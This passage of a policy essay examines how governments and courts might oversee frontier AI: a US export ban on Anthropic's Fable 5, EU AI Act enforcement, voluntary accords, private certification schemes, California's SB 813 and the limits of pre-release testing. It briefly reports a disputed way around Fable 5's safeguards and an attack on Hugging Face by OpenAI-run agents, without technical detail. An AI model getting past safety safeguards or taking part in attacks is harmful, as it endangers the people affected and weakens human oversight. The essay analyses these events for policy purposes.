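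The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House official, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. He said the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Anthropic said the technique had revealed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Neither side published enough evidence to settle the matter.

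In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that officials had acted on the government's own risk assessment. He confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order and said they did not have to (S&P Global (2026)). The government had lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for and deal with security risks.

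The episode shows that a government can, within hours, stop a leading developer from selling a model, but it is weaker evidence that the government can stop a dangerous model from being used. The order applied to foreigners, so Anthropic's American staff could have kept using both models in their own work. Rozenshtein adds that a ban on foreign employees might exclude some of the researchers best able to fix the problem.

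### Europe's powers and a voluntary accord

The European Commission has a firmer legal basis. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $40 billion could be fined up to $1.2 billion, 400 times the largest penalty for a single violation in Illinois.

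However, the Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the European market. Its recitals exclude a model used only for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that only speeds up its developer's research could therefore remain outside the Commission's authority until the developer sells it.

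On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. AP reports that the accord is voluntary and that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. Self-regulation is weak in a one-shot game because a company could break its promises just when a large lead made this most tempting.

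A company's promise is more credible if officials can punish the company for breaking it. In June Trump had ordered agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could show models to the government up to 30 days before release. When asked how the government would get the next developer to take part, Kessler replied that companies now knew the government had "tools" at its disposal to restrict their models.

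### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Officials may not know enough to write good rules for frontier AI, and governments rarely pay enough to hire the people who do. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic have proposed "regulatory markets" to deal with this. The government would decide what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve it. Each developer would have to hire one. The private regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government could revoke the licence of any that failed.

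Judging a regulator by its safety record works much better for frequent accidents than for rare ones. If the target is no more than one catastrophe in 1,000 years, a regulator that allows one in 100 years is ten times too lax, but it still has a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years. The government would therefore have to judge the regulator's methods instead, which requires the expertise it was trying to buy.

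In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary system of oversight by private bodies that the government authorises. If a body certified that a developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would be protected from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models. Oversight would apply to the company as a whole instead of individual models, so it could cover models that the company only used internally.

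He makes a reasonable case for the exchange. A developer that expects to pay $100 million a year in misuse claims will join if the certified safeguards cost $60 million. If those safeguards prevent $300 million of expected harm, most of it in catastrophes too large for the developer to pay for, the public gains far more than it loses from weaker deterrence. The developer also learns what it has to do in advance, rather than from a jury years later.

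The objection to certification is that a certified developer has little reason to do more than the certificate requires. Weil makes the same complaint about negligence law. In both cases, the precautions missing from the standard may be the most valuable ones. Insurers that inspect developers could also set private standards without taking away a victim's right to sue.

Ball's protection concerns misuse by customers, so it is narrower than this objection may suggest. It should not have protected OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI was running its own agents. A larger problem is that the scheme relies on fear of lawsuits to persuade developers to join. A developer that expects to be beyond the reach of the courts gains nothing from protection against lawsuits, so the scheme offers the least to the company that Askell and colleagues worry about.

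California considered such an exchange and dropped it. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill, SB 813. LegiPlex's summary of the 2025 version, *California Senate Bill SB813*, describes a legal presumption that might have protected developers of certified models. By the summer of 2026, the bill would instead have created a state commission to write safety standards, and technology trade associations opposed it.

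The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has neither the presumption nor the commission. It requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for recognising "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks, but no developer has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit carried out to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A good audit may help a careful developer defend itself, but a victim can still show that the developer should have done more.

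### Congress after the November elections

Congress had passed none of the federal proposals by early December 2026, and even the Democratic majorities elected in November will need some Republican votes to pass one. AP reported on 4 December that lawmakers had not agreed on which ideas to put into a law or whether it should override state rules.

The FRONTIER Act has some support from both parties, with 11 co-sponsors in mid-November. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking it and may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. Her version would add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help to build their successors. This would address internal use more directly than anything in Illinois's law, but without Obernolte the bill could lose the Republican votes it needs.

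### What auditors cannot foresee

These rules depend on foresight too. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" one, and Anthropic's draft would let a judge act only on a foreseeable danger. After a sudden jump, a developer could tell an auditor that no earlier model had behaved this way, just as it would tell a court in a negligence case.

The scope of a rule can become outdated. Ball notes that many early proposals covered only models trained with at least a certain amount of computing power, and would have missed the first reasoning models even though they were plainly at the frontier. Illinois closed part of this gap by also counting the computing power used in later training. Legislators could do this because they had already seen how reasoning models were made.

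Testing has similar limits. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic worked with the American and British governments and several outside organisations, which together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat its safeguards. Within three days of the release, officials became concerned about a new way around the safeguards. Anthropic says the technique was trivial, in which case the testers missed little. But if Sacks is right, they missed something serious in a model only slightly ahead of its predecessors, and they would have known less about what to look for in a model ten years ahead.

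Regulators still have one advantage over courts, which need an injury and a cause before they can hold a developer liable. A regulator can require a developer to wait until someone understands what a new model can do, but only if the law puts the burden of proof on the developer. In his June essay, Amodei compared AI models to aircraft and wanted the government to block those that failed to meet high safety standards. His company's October draft would instead require the government to convince a judge that a model was dangerous. After a sudden jump in capabilities, it may be impossible to prove either that a model is safe or that it is dangerous, so whether the developer could release it would depend on who had the burden of proof.

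Requiring developers to prove that their models are safe would delay many harmless models and still miss some dangerous ones. The 737 MAX needed FAA approval before it could carry passengers, and the FAA approved it without the information that Boeing had concealed. An approval rule for AI would also have to cover models before release. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, and a rule that began at release would not have covered that use.
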